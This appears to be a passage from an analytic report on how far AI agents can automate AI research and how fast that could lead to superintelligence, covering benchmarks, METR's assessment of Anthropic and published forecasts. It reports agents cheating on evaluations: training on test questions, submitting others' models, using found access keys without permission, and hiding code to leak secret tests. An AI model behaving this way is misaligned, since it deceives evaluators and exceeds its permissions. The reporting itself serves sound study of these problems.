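| Competition mathematics | 15.0 | 16.7 | 26.7 |
| Creative writing | 13.6 | 37.2 | 49.2 |
| Weighted average | 36.5 | 30.8 | 44.8 |

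The raw model's average is 4.5, so GPT-5.6 Sol closed 79% of the gap to the developer's version. In March, Claude Opus 4.6 closed 36% of the corresponding gap across all four models. The two figures cover different sets of models, but that alone can't explain such a large improvement.

Even if the agents fully matched the developers' results, they would not be equal to the developers' teams. The developers used thousands of chip-hours and had to produce one general-purpose model, while each agent could train a model for a single test. Agents can also score well by competently applying published methods, which is a large part of a research engineer's work but a small part of a leading scientist's.

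AI agents have done better than people on at least one open research problem, which is how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgments. A strong model trained this way loses some of its performance, and the aim is to recover as much of that loss as possible. In April 2026, Wen and colleagues at Anthropic described an automated weak-to-strong researcher, a group of Claude agents that proposed ideas, tested them and shared their findings. The agents recovered nearly all of the loss, whereas human researchers had recovered about a quarter after a week's work. The problem suited the agents because a computer could score every attempt. The best method brought no clear gain when Anthropic tried it on a production model, which suggests that the agents had partly adapted to the test conditions.

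### Research taste

Choosing what to work on is harder to test, and researchers have mostly tested the narrower skill of predicting which of two ideas will score higher on a benchmark. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) found that the leading models of early 2025, including o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did no better than chance, even when they could look up related papers. Specially trained models did much better, and Chan, Padarath and colleagues report that these models outperformed human experts in some cases. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) trained small models on past results in language processing, and they matched or beat the leading general models. The paper didn't establish whether a research team would get more done by following the models' advice.

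*Language Models as AI Research World Models* (October 2026) tested how well models can predict the results of AI experiments. It collected over 2,600 experimental results from nine research settings, which together had used more than 171,000 hours of H100 time. Models ranked untried experiments more accurately when they could draw on earlier results from the same setting, which raised the correlation between predicted and actual order by 0.27. When the models chose which experiments to run under a fixed limit, the best improvement they found was 15.8% larger with earlier results from the same setting, and 11.6% larger with results from other settings, than without earlier results.

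Across 13 models, adding this experience could help more than switching to a different model or letting it reason for longer. If taste comes largely from experience, AI companies are well placed to supply that experience, because they have records of nearly every experiment they have run, including the failures that never appear in papers. That would make a short gap between an Automated Coder (AC) and a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) more likely. But a 15.8% larger improvement is modest, and in all these studies someone else had already written down the options. A scientist with exceptional taste often contributes by proposing an experiment that nobody else had considered.

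METR's November update tested research taste more closely by asking models to design new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers then scored. The researchers considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing an evaluation is real AI research, and METR's staff are experts in it, so the design test is better evidence about taste than a prediction benchmark. However, it is a single measurement by one organisation. Time horizons have years of data, but nobody has a series of scores showing how fast models are improving at designing research.

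Progress in coding is a poor guide to progress in taste. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that AI progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work without such checks. Taste could still improve quickly as a side effect of better general reasoning, and the weak-to-strong agents did come up with useful ideas of their own. But they could test each idea immediately, which made it less important to choose the right ideas to try.

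### Interpreting results and reporting them honestly

AI systems already make charts and look for patterns across experiments, but few tests isolate the ability to draw the right conclusion from a surprising result. The closest evidence comes from systems that produce whole papers. Lu and colleagues described one, the AI Scientist, in *Nature* in March 2026. It proposes an idea, writes the code, runs the experiments and writes up the findings. Its developers submitted three of its papers to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and reviewers scored one highly enough for acceptance. Workshops accept a far larger share of submissions than the main conference does, and the test took place in 2025 with much weaker models than today's. The result shows that AI could produce a passable minor paper from start to finish, which is well short of what a top researcher does.

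Dishonest results are a more serious obstacle. Some agents in PostTrainBench trained on the test questions. Others downloaded a model that its developer had already post-trained and submitted it as their own, or used access keys they found to generate data without permission. Rank and colleagues used another language model to detect rule-breaking and gave the offending runs the raw model's score.

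Stronger models still cheat on tests. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same standard agent software. In one task, the model hid code in its interim submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended heavily on how it counted these attempts. The cheating took skill, so it isn't evidence that the model was incapable of the work, but it makes the model's successes less informative about its ability.

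In a research organisation, a false success can do more harm than a failed run because colleagues may spend weeks building on it. People who catch a colleague faking one result usually recheck that colleague's other results, but a company with millions of AI researchers couldn't do that by hand. Anthropic's automatic monitors flag about 100,000 agent transcripts a week for closer inspection, and only about 50 reach a human reviewer, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Those monitors check mainly for dangerous behaviour. Finding mistaken conclusions would require a person or another AI system to understand the research.

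### From the tests to the job

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) reported that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

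OpenAI's November figures are lower than METR's time horizons would suggest. On research tasks that OpenAI estimated would take a person two to four hours, agents succeeded without human help 46% of the time in October, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Fitting a curve to these figures as METR does gives a 50% time horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. The fit is very rough because it uses only two points for each month, but it puts the October horizon for real research tasks at about a twentieth of the working week that METR's tests suggest.

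Some of that difference comes from how the two organisations measure human time. METR's testers are new to each task, and METR likens them to new hires or freelancers. An OpenAI researcher already knows the project, so a job that takes the researcher three hours might take one of METR's testers a day or more. OpenAI's agents also included models older than the latest one. The rest probably comes from the work itself. METR's tasks have complete instructions and automatic scoring, while a researcher's request may leave out half of what the agent needs to know. METR has found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scores.

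This gap is closing at a measurable rate. OpenAI's figures imply that the horizon for its research tasks doubles about every five months, a little more slowly than METR's horizon. At that pace, agents would complete half of OpenAI's week-long tasks without help by about mid-2028, a few months after OpenAI's target date for an automated researcher. Progress could be faster than this, because researchers tend to hand over harder work as agents improve, which holds down the measured success rate.

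Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* tracks how much of the company's AI research its model Claude leads. It uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involvement. At AL4, AI does most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises. Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but Anthropic found no task that Claude did with full autonomy.

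To get these figures, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records and internal messages and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the automation level. Having the company's own model rate its own importance is an obvious weakness, and Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators check the numbers. Written records may also leave out much of the thinking behind choosing a research direction, which would make the automated share look too large.

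The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months can't be extended in a straight line to 100%. Companies automate the easiest tasks first, and a task counts as AI-led on the scale even if its success depends on a person having asked for the right thing. The tasks AI can't do also limit the benefit. Under Tadepalli's formula, unlimited AI labour that could do only 26% of the tasks would raise research output at most about 2.2-fold.

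Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which have the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI studies AI trends and does little model training, so a model could fail at these tasks and still be an excellent engineer at an AI company. But a SAR would need the ordinary professional judgment that the tasks require, and top benchmark scores evidently don't guarantee it.

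Outsiders may be able to anticipate an AC, because coding benchmarks and company figures both show steady trends. They would have much less warning of a SAR, because existing measures of research taste are either too narrow or too new to show how long the last part of the job will take to automate. A company could build a SAR before anyone had developed a test for one.

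## How much is AI already speeding up AI research?

AI systems can speed up research long before they can do a top researcher's whole job. By October 2026, Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had before October 2025, and AI was probably a large part of the reason. If so, better AI began speeding up AI research before any system reached expert level, and part of the speedup that forecasters expect from a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) has already happened. There is also now some evidence of how much extra research labour a company can use before it runs short of chips.

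### Code, labour and progress

Published estimates of the speed-up range from slightly below 1x to 12x, mostly because they measure different things. Some measure code volume, which is how much code a company's staff produce. Others measure labour uplift, the factor by which AI multiplies the effective work of researchers, including planning experiments and reading results as well as coding. Still others measure the pace of progress, which is how fast the company's models improve compared with an earlier period, and which depends on chips as well as people. In the same month, a company could produce 8 times as much code, do 2.8 times as much research work and improve its models only 1.4 times as fast.

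### Trials and surveys

In the best-known experiment on labour uplift, run in early 2025, METR randomly chose the tasks on which experienced open-source developers could use AI. The developers took 19% longer with AI, yet they believed it had made them about 20% faster. They were using models from the time of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the slowdown is weak evidence about today's tools. Their misjudgment still matters because much of the later evidence consists of people's own estimates.

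METR (2026) explained in February that when it tried to repeat the experiment, more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Developers who gain the most from AI are probably the most likely to refuse, which would make the measured speed-up too low. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it could not reliably time developers who ran several AI agents at once. The raw results are some evidence of a speed-up, but METR calls them very weak evidence of its size.

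Surveys don't need a comparison group working without AI. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers about their use of AI around March 2026, with one question about speed and three about the value of what they produced. Speed and value can differ because people may use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped as not worth the time. Respondents estimated their uplift at around twofold on average. METR considers surveys a useful addition to other evidence, but flawed because people have difficulty answering complicated questions about quantities.

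Anthropic's staff report larger gains, with a median of fourfold in March 2026 and an informal figure of about twelvefold by the autumn. They have the best models and the most practice, but they may also want their employer's product to succeed. An earlier internal survey had more basic faults. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) criticised the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

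A pilot experiment in November suggests a way around developers' refusal to work without AI. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), every participant had eight hours of active working time to make the same model fine-tuning script run faster. METR randomly assigned them Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because everyone had the same task, the result can't come from people choosing easier or less useful work. However, the experiment used a single, automatically scored engineering task, and it compared Fable 5 with an older AI system rather than with no AI.

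### What eight times as much code implies

Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used this figure to estimate labour uplift. In the simplest version of Kwa's model, research work is

Y = C^β × N^(1−β)

where C is the amount of code, N is the amount of everything else researchers do, and β is the share of their time that went to coding before AI. If β is one half and AI helps only with code, an eightfold rise in C multiplies research work by √8, or 2.83.

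This result barely changes with the elasticity of substitution between code and other work. If the elasticity is 0.5, extra code is a poor substitute for other work, and researchers would have moved much of their time out of coding. AI must then have made coding about 23 times as fast for them to produce eight times as much code, and the time saved gives an uplift of 2.75. With an elasticity of 3, researchers would spend nearly all their time coding, so AI would need to make coding only 4.2 times as fast, and the uplift would be 3.07. An elasticity of zero is impossible because code volume could then have no more than doubled.

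A more serious problem is that eight times as many lines may not mean eight times as much useful code. In the 2025 trial, developers added very roughly 1.8 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code has become longer by the same factor, the real increase is about 4.4-fold, and Kwa's estimate falls to around 2. Researchers also write code they would never have written by hand, such as a tool that draws a map of a project's tasks, and some may write more because coding has become more fun.

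Longer code probably can't explain most of the increase. Output per contributor was 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, when AI was already writing most of the code. It rose to 5.8 times and then 8 times the old level over the next two quarters, and Kwa doubts that the newer models write much wordier code. The calculation also leaves out AI's help with work other than coding. If AI made that work 1.3 times as productive, the uplift would rise from 2.83 to 3.22. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, though some colleagues at METR disagree.

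Progress speeds up less than labour grows because the stock of chips limits how many ideas researchers can test. Kwa uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, in which research progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. A labour uplift of 2.83 then makes algorithms improve 1.77 times as fast. If software supplied half of past progress and training compute keeps growing as before, the overall pace is 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.77, or about 1.4 times what it was. This is consistent with Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that AI's contribution was "well short of" doubling its pace of progress.

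### METR's assessment of Anthropic

By the autumn, the estimate was higher. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) measures the pace of progress directly, using data that outsiders normally don't see. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined Anthropic's records on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They also held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

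METR is funded by donations and took no payment for the work, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself. It relied on the scores Anthropic had recorded for them.

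The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR fitted one trend to models from March 2024 to October 2025 and another to later models. The newer trend rises about 29 points a year, so the earlier one must have risen about 15.

| Estimate | Pace relative to March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
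| Anthropic's models, other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | Around 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty within one way of analysing the data. Other reasonable analyses give anything from almost no acceleration to nearly a tripling. The figure across all developers is lower, which METR says may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were understated or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Scores on some of Anthropic's benchmarks are also close to the maximum, which makes further improvement harder to see.

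METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but says this estimate is substantially uncertain. Other factors probably mattered more when progress first sped up in late 2025. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It found that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though researchers saw "signs of life". The acceleration therefore seems to come mostly from people working with AI, well before a SAR exists.

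*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. Anthropic removed the details of this finding from the public version, so outsiders can't tell whether METR tested for a shortage of experiment compute or simply saw no sign of one. Anthropic also redacted METR's estimates of algorithmic progress and several intermediate measures. In total, it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other AI developers move faster.

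The 80% guess is especially hard to assess because METR's reasons for crediting AI are almost entirely redacted, whereas readers can compare the index scores with public benchmarks. Anthropic could not have reversed the result, because METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions and to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. But METR acknowledges that it might lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions.

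Anthropic's own figures were close to METR's. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but Anthropic also said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from the private data that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

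### From a doubled pace to a tenfold uplift

If AI really has doubled the overall pace, it must have sped up researchers by much more. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and has not seen the redacted evidence.

The estimate divides growth in effective compute between training compute and better algorithms. Growth in training compute has not sped up, so algorithms must account for all of the extra progress. Suppose each source used to contribute half a unit of progress a year. For total progress to double to two units, algorithms must now contribute one and a half, three times as much as before. If algorithms used to supply two thirds of progress, they need to improve only 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the acceleration and AI's share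 of it.

To estimate the labour uplift from algorithmic progress, Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally and that their elasticity of substitution is 1, so research output is proportional to √(labour × compute). With experiment compute on its old trend, doubling research output takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times, which gives a labour uplift of 4 to 9.

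The final step accounts for ideas becoming harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, so the same uplift produces less progress after several months. Cotra concludes that the uplift needed today may be around 10, but stresses that it could be substantially more or less. An uplift of 10 means that each researcher gets ten days of work done in a day, which speeds up research far more than having ten times as many staff. If parallel work is as inefficient as the lowest estimates suggest (λ = 0.4), a company would need more than 300 times as many researchers to get the same effect.

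The answer depends most on the first number. The table applies Cotra's method to several of METR's estimates, assuming that half of past progress came from algorithms and that AI caused all of the acceleration. It leaves out the final adjustment for ideas getting harder to find.

| Overall pace | Speed of algorithmic progress | Labour uplift needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
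| 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 1.9 times | 2.8 times | 7.8 times |
| 2.9 times | 4.8 times | 23 times |

If Anthropic's pace has risen only 1.4-fold, its researchers need an uplift of 3.2, not far above Kwa's estimate for the spring. Changing the other assumptions has less effect. Using Greenblatt's weights instead of equal ones lowers Cotra's range from 4–9 to 3.5–7.4. If AI caused 80% of a doubling, the uplift needed at the start falls from 9 to about 7.

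The adjustment for harder ideas can be large. Suppose the returns figure (r) is 1.9, the central estimate for language models, and software efficiency used to double every six months. After three months at two to three times the old speed, the required uplift rises from a range of 4 to 9 to a range of about 6 to 19. After six months, the range is about 8 to 39. Cotra's figure of 10 falls within both adjusted ranges, but they are so wide that this is only weak support for it.

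The figure of 10 is also close to the twelvefold uplift that Anthropic's staff report, but self-reports are weak evidence. If staff overestimate AI's help by the same proportion as the developers in the 2025 trial did, their true uplift is about eightfold. Nobody knows whether the error grows as AI does more of the work.

The growth in code volume suggests an uplift below 10. In Kwa's model, for the uplift to be 10, the increase in code times the increase in all other work must equal 100. Anthropic's researchers would need, for example, to produce 25 times as much code and do everything else four times as productively. Code volume was growing fast enough that the increase might have been well above eightfold by October. A fourfold gain in everything else is harder to believe, because AI systems still do badly on tests of research taste. An uplift between 3 and 8 fits the evidence better,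 and if that is right, AI alone probably did not double the pace of progress.

Even so, a large uplift would tell us something about compute bottlenecks. With equal weights and an elasticity of 0.5, research effort can at most double without extra chips for experiments, so algorithms could not have improved three times as fast. Cotra's milder assumption would leave plenty of room for further acceleration. Under that assumption, the 900-fold increase in research labour from Forethought's example would make algorithms improve 30 times as fast as before AI, and the overall pace would be about 15 times the old one before diminishing returns set in.

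### Did extra chips help?

Tadepalli (2026) disputes the 80% guess in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. Anthropic's researchers can use more experiments once AI makes them more productive, so the company has a strong reason to give them more chips. In Tadepalli's analysis, allowing for the extra chips reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half.

Greenblatt's formula shows why the effect is so large. Tripling the pace of algorithmic progress takes a labour uplift of 7.4 if only labour increases, but an uplift of 3 is enough if experiment compute rises in proportion to labour. METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule out such a rise in experiment compute, because a company can give more chips to its researchers while its final training runs grow at the usual rate. Experiment compute adds to the speedup only if it grew faster than before, since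 its earlier growth is already part of the old pace.

If Anthropic bought the extra chips only because AI had made its researchers more productive, one could still reasonably attribute Anthropic's speedup to AI. But that is less helpful for predicting a software intelligence explosion, in which extra chips would no longer contribute.

Company records could largely settle the question. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities work and safety work, but Anthropic dropped that part of the project before METR reached a conclusion. In September, Anthropic had proposed that AI companies publish three measurements, including compute allocation. If companies regularly published separate figures for the compute used on experiments, final training runs and running AI workers, readers could see how much of the acceleration came from chips.

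### Can outsiders see an acceleration?

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, argued in September 2026 that no intelligence explosion was visible. The public record gives that view some support. Mowshowitz (2026), who expects rapid self-improvement, grants in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise no change in the rate of progress.

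Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the company's earlier trend on AECI. Claude Opus 4.7, which came out later, scored only about one point above that trend, within the margin of error. Mythos models are larger than Opus models, so the jump may have come from training a bigger model. If AI had permanently sped up all of Anthropic's research, Opus 4.7 should have benefited too, unless the gains took longer to reach a released model.

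The scores of models that Anthropic had not released continue to rise steeply after Mythos, which a single jump can't explain. Mowshowitz reports that including recent internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 times to about 1.9. METR dates models from when most of Anthropic's employees could use them, which is the right date for measuring research because a model can help to build its successor months before the public sees it. dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as the earlier one also fits the scores well, which would make the lasting acceleration smaller than METR's main estimate.

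Few people had predicted even that much. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. This surprise suggests that researchers had been underestimating how much AI systems well below expert level would help them, though it is a poor basis for predicting what happens next.

Progress has also accelerated before for reasons that had little to do with automated research. The speed-up that Epoch AI found on three of its four measures began around the release of the first reasoning models in 2024, and the most likely cause was a new way of training and using models. A similar change could explain the latest acceleration, and a public chart of scores doesn't show whether the cause was a new method or automated research. However, METR's baseline includes more than a year of progress with reasoning models, so their first appearance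 can't account for a further doubling after October 2025.

Naam's conclusion and METR's estimate may both be right, because the pace of progress could double once and then stay constant, whereas an explosion requires it to keep rising. METR fitted a straight line to each of two periods and compared them, which can't show whether progress was still speeding up at the end. Even with full automation, a returns figure of 1.2 would raise the pace by only about 30% in a year, too little to detect when the estimate's interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8. Cotra shows that a compounding speed-up could lead to superintelligence within a year, but a one-time step fits the index scores nearly as well as a compounding speed-up does.

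### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

Evidence from a second company, OpenAI, suggests a sharper change. Its paper *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) reports the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models back to GPT-3.5. Pretraining is the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. The loss measures how poorly the model predicts text it has not seen, here OpenAI's own code. A model that typically gives the correct next token a probability of one in four has a loss of about 1.39 (the natural logarithm of 4). If that probability rises to one in three, the loss falls to about 1.10.

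METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that OpenAI's pretraining loss had fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to training compute, would have predicted a slowdown, because they imply that each tenfold increase in effective compute removes roughly the same fraction of the remaining avoidable loss. If that fraction were a tenth, avoidable loss would fall from 1 to 0.9 and then to 0.81, with each drop smaller than the last.

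Under those laws, a sevenfold faster fall in loss means that the growth rate of effective compute rose at least sevenfold. That is far more than the doubling METR found in Anthropic's benchmark scores. OpenAI may have made an unusually large training run, or found a method that changes the relationship between compute and loss. Its newer models may also have trained on more code similar to the test's. A few months of data aren't enough to tell which of these happened, or whether the faster decline will last.

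OpenAI's record prompted Anthropic to publish a pretraining loss curve for its own models, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). That curve also declines over time. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, considers loss an excellent research tool because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But it does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve scientific problems and write code. A company could therefore build a much better AI researcher without any change in its loss, or reduce its loss sharply before learning how to turn the better model into a better researcher.

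## How long do published forecasts give, and how do they reach their dates?

Published forecasts of the time between expert-level AI and superintelligence range from a few months to several decades. The shortest come from models that combine estimates of how much research remains and how much AI would speed it up, both of which are largely guesswork. Since November 2026, several forecasters have also moved their dates for expert-level AI much earlier, to 2027 or soon after.

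### AI 2027: human working time divided by speed-up

Kokotajlo and Lifland wrote the forecast behind *AI 2027* in April 2025. They estimated how long human researchers would need to get from each milestone to the next with no help from AI and no additional chips. They then estimated how much AI would speed up research at each milestone, and ran simulations in which the speed-up rises from one milestone's value to the next.

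Their first gap runs from a superhuman coder to a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). They gave a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder would already be a SAR or very close to one, which they counted as no gap. They gave a 25% chance that it would lack only skills that new training problems could teach without much more computing power, which would take people about two years. They gave a 30% chance that it would need training with far more computing power and a 30% chance that a scientific idea would be missing, and estimated about five years of human work for each. If there is a gap, their median is four years of human work, with an 80% interval from 1.5 to 10 years.

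They estimated that a superhuman coder would make software research 5 times as fast and a SAR 25 times as fast. Four years of human work takes 0.8 years at the first speed and 0.16 years at the second, so the answer lies in between. If the speed-up grows by a constant proportion with each year's worth of human work, the gap takes

t = (H / s₀) × (1 − s₀/s₁) / ln(s₁/s₀)

calendar years, where H is the human working time and s₀ and s₁ are the speed-ups at the start and the end. With H at 4, t is 0.40 years. The 15% chance of no gap lowers the median H to about 3.4 years, and t to 0.34 years, or four months. The formula gives almost exactly the published medians for all three gaps:

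| Gap | Human working time | Speed-up | Formula | Published median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to SAR | 3.4 years | 5 to 25 times | 0.34 years | 0.3 years |
| SAR to an AI vastly better than the best human researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 times | 0.30 years | 0.3 years |
| That AI to superintelligence | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 times | 0.16 years | 0.16 years |

These median gaps add up to about ten months, but the published median dates for the whole transition are thirteen months apart. The difference arises because each gap could last much longer than its median but can't be shorter than zero.

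The later human working times depend on a long chain of assumptions. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that people need 10 years of research to automate a median researcher at an AI company and 5 more to reach a SAR, which multiplies total research by 1.5. They defined the next gap as twice as large in skill, so total research must grow by a factor of 1.5 × 1.5, from 15 years to about 34, an increase of 19 years. If the step from median researcher to SAR took 10 years, the same method would give 60 years instead of 19. Their 80% interval for the last gap runs from 2.4 to a million years of human work.

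The speed-up estimates are no better supported. One method of reaching the 25-fold figure started with guesses from six AI safety researchers. Their median guess was that with a tenth of the computing power, they would work at 60% of their usual speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40% for leading AI companies and, from this, estimated that researchers working 30 times as fast on the same chips would make progress 7 times as fast. Further guesses about the researchers' numbers, talent and lack of variety raised the estimate to 26 times. A second method gave 24. A third, which multiplied separate sources of speed-up, gave 417, but Kokotajlo and Lifland set it aside because it felt too high.

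Even so, moderate errors would leave the transition short. Halving every speed-up would double every gap and raise the total from about ten months to about 19. The transition would take decades only if the estimated human working times were far too low or the feedback failed altogether. The published intervals allow for this, since they put the arrival of superintelligence anywhere from June 2027 to after 2100. Forecasters from the company FutureSearch used the same framework and got longer medians, of about half a year for the first gap and a year for the second.

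### Forethought: years of progress in one year

Forethought's *How quick and big* model avoids the problem of estimating how much research separates one milestone from another. It starts when a company deploys ASARA, which can fully automate AI research but is less capable than a SAR, and measures how much progress follows. Forethought ran simulations with ranges for three main quantities:

| Quantity | Range | Median |
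|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 to 32 times | 8 times |
| Returns to research effort (r), adjusted for limited compute | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.2 |
| Room for improvement before software reaches its limits | A million-fold to 10¹⁶-fold | Not given |

Forethought's model gives about a 60% chance that at least three years of AI progress will happen within one year, and about a 20% chance of ten years of progress. The chances of the same amounts of progress within four months are about 40% and 10%. A year of progress is the usual yearly gain from chips and software together. Forethought assumes that software supplied half of past progress, so fitting three years into one requires software to improve six times as fast as before.

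The initial speed-up largely determines the one-year results. Its range alone implies a 60% chance of at least a sixfold speed-up and a 17% chance of at least the 20-fold speed-up needed for ten years of progress. Both figures are close to the full model's results because, over a year, simulations in which feedback accelerates progress roughly balance those in which progress slows down. Feedback matters more over shorter periods. Three years of progress in four months requires an average 18-fold speed-up, and the initial range implies only a 21% chance of that, about half the full model's figure.

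Forethought and *AI 2027* both use answers from the same five current or former employees of AI companies to estimate the initial speed-up, so their rough agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. When asked directly how much 30 copies of every colleague, each working at 30 times human speed, would accelerate overall progress, the five gave answers with a geometric mean of 5 times. Multiplying their estimates for the separate sources of speed-up gave 14 times.

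The room for improvement is even harder to estimate. Forethought thinks training could become about 10,000 times as efficient before it matched human learning, and then guesses how far AI could go beyond that. It describes the whole model as a "back-of-the-envelope calculation". Forethought roughly estimates a 20% chance of a faster intelligence explosion than in Kokotajlo and Lifland's median forecast.

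OpenAI took about three years to get from GPT-3.5 to o3, its reasoning model of early 2025. Forethought thinks a company that made an equal advance from ASARA would have systems well beyond people in many broad fields. That would be enough to displace human researchers from AI research and perhaps from much else.

### Why the AI Futures Model gave later dates

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced the *AI 2027* method with a simulation, the AI Futures Model. The first stage extends METR's time horizons until they reach a length that the forecasters think corresponds to an Automated Coder (AC). In the second, AI systems improve in research taste until they match the best human researcher, at which point they count as SARs. In the third, fully automated research continues towards the limits of software. Unlike in the earlier forecast of the transition, the stock of chips keeps growing.

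With Eli Lifland's settings, the earlier model put the superhuman coder in January 2027, and the new one put it five years later, in December 2031. About two of those years came from a lower estimate of how much AI would help with research before that point. The old model had implicitly assumed that ideas don't get harder to find, so AI that doubled the speed of research would keep progress at double speed indefinitely. It had also overestimated the help from partly capable systems, in part because of a programming error. Slower growth in chips and staff added another year, the need for experiment compute added one, and revised estimates of the time-horizon trend and related quantities added the last. Most of the five-year shift therefore came from corrections to the model, and little of it came from disappointing AI systems.

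The transition also became longer. In the *AI 2027* model, each doubling of AI's contribution to research took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. In the new model's median case, improvements in research taste alone would make each doubling take 1.2 times as long as the last. If the first doubling took four months, five doublings would take 11 months at a ratio of 0.7 and 30 months at 1.2. The forecasters estimated the new ratio from how quickly AI systems had passed through the range of human ability on other skills. They were very uncertain about this ratio, and doublings became shorter in 38% of their simulations.

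Lifland's simulations gave a 26% chance of going from AC to superintelligence in under a year and a 43% chance in under three years. He raised these to 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out AI's help in designing and making chips. That help matters more over three years than over one because factories take time to build.

### Revisions in April and August 2026

The dates moved closer again in April, when Daniel Kokotajlo brought the median for an AC forward to mid-2028, partly because time horizons seemed to be doubling every four months instead of every five and a half. He also reduced the time horizon an AC would need, at an 80% success rate, from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. The doubling time is based on measurements, but the method also depends heavily on the required time horizon, which nobody can measure.

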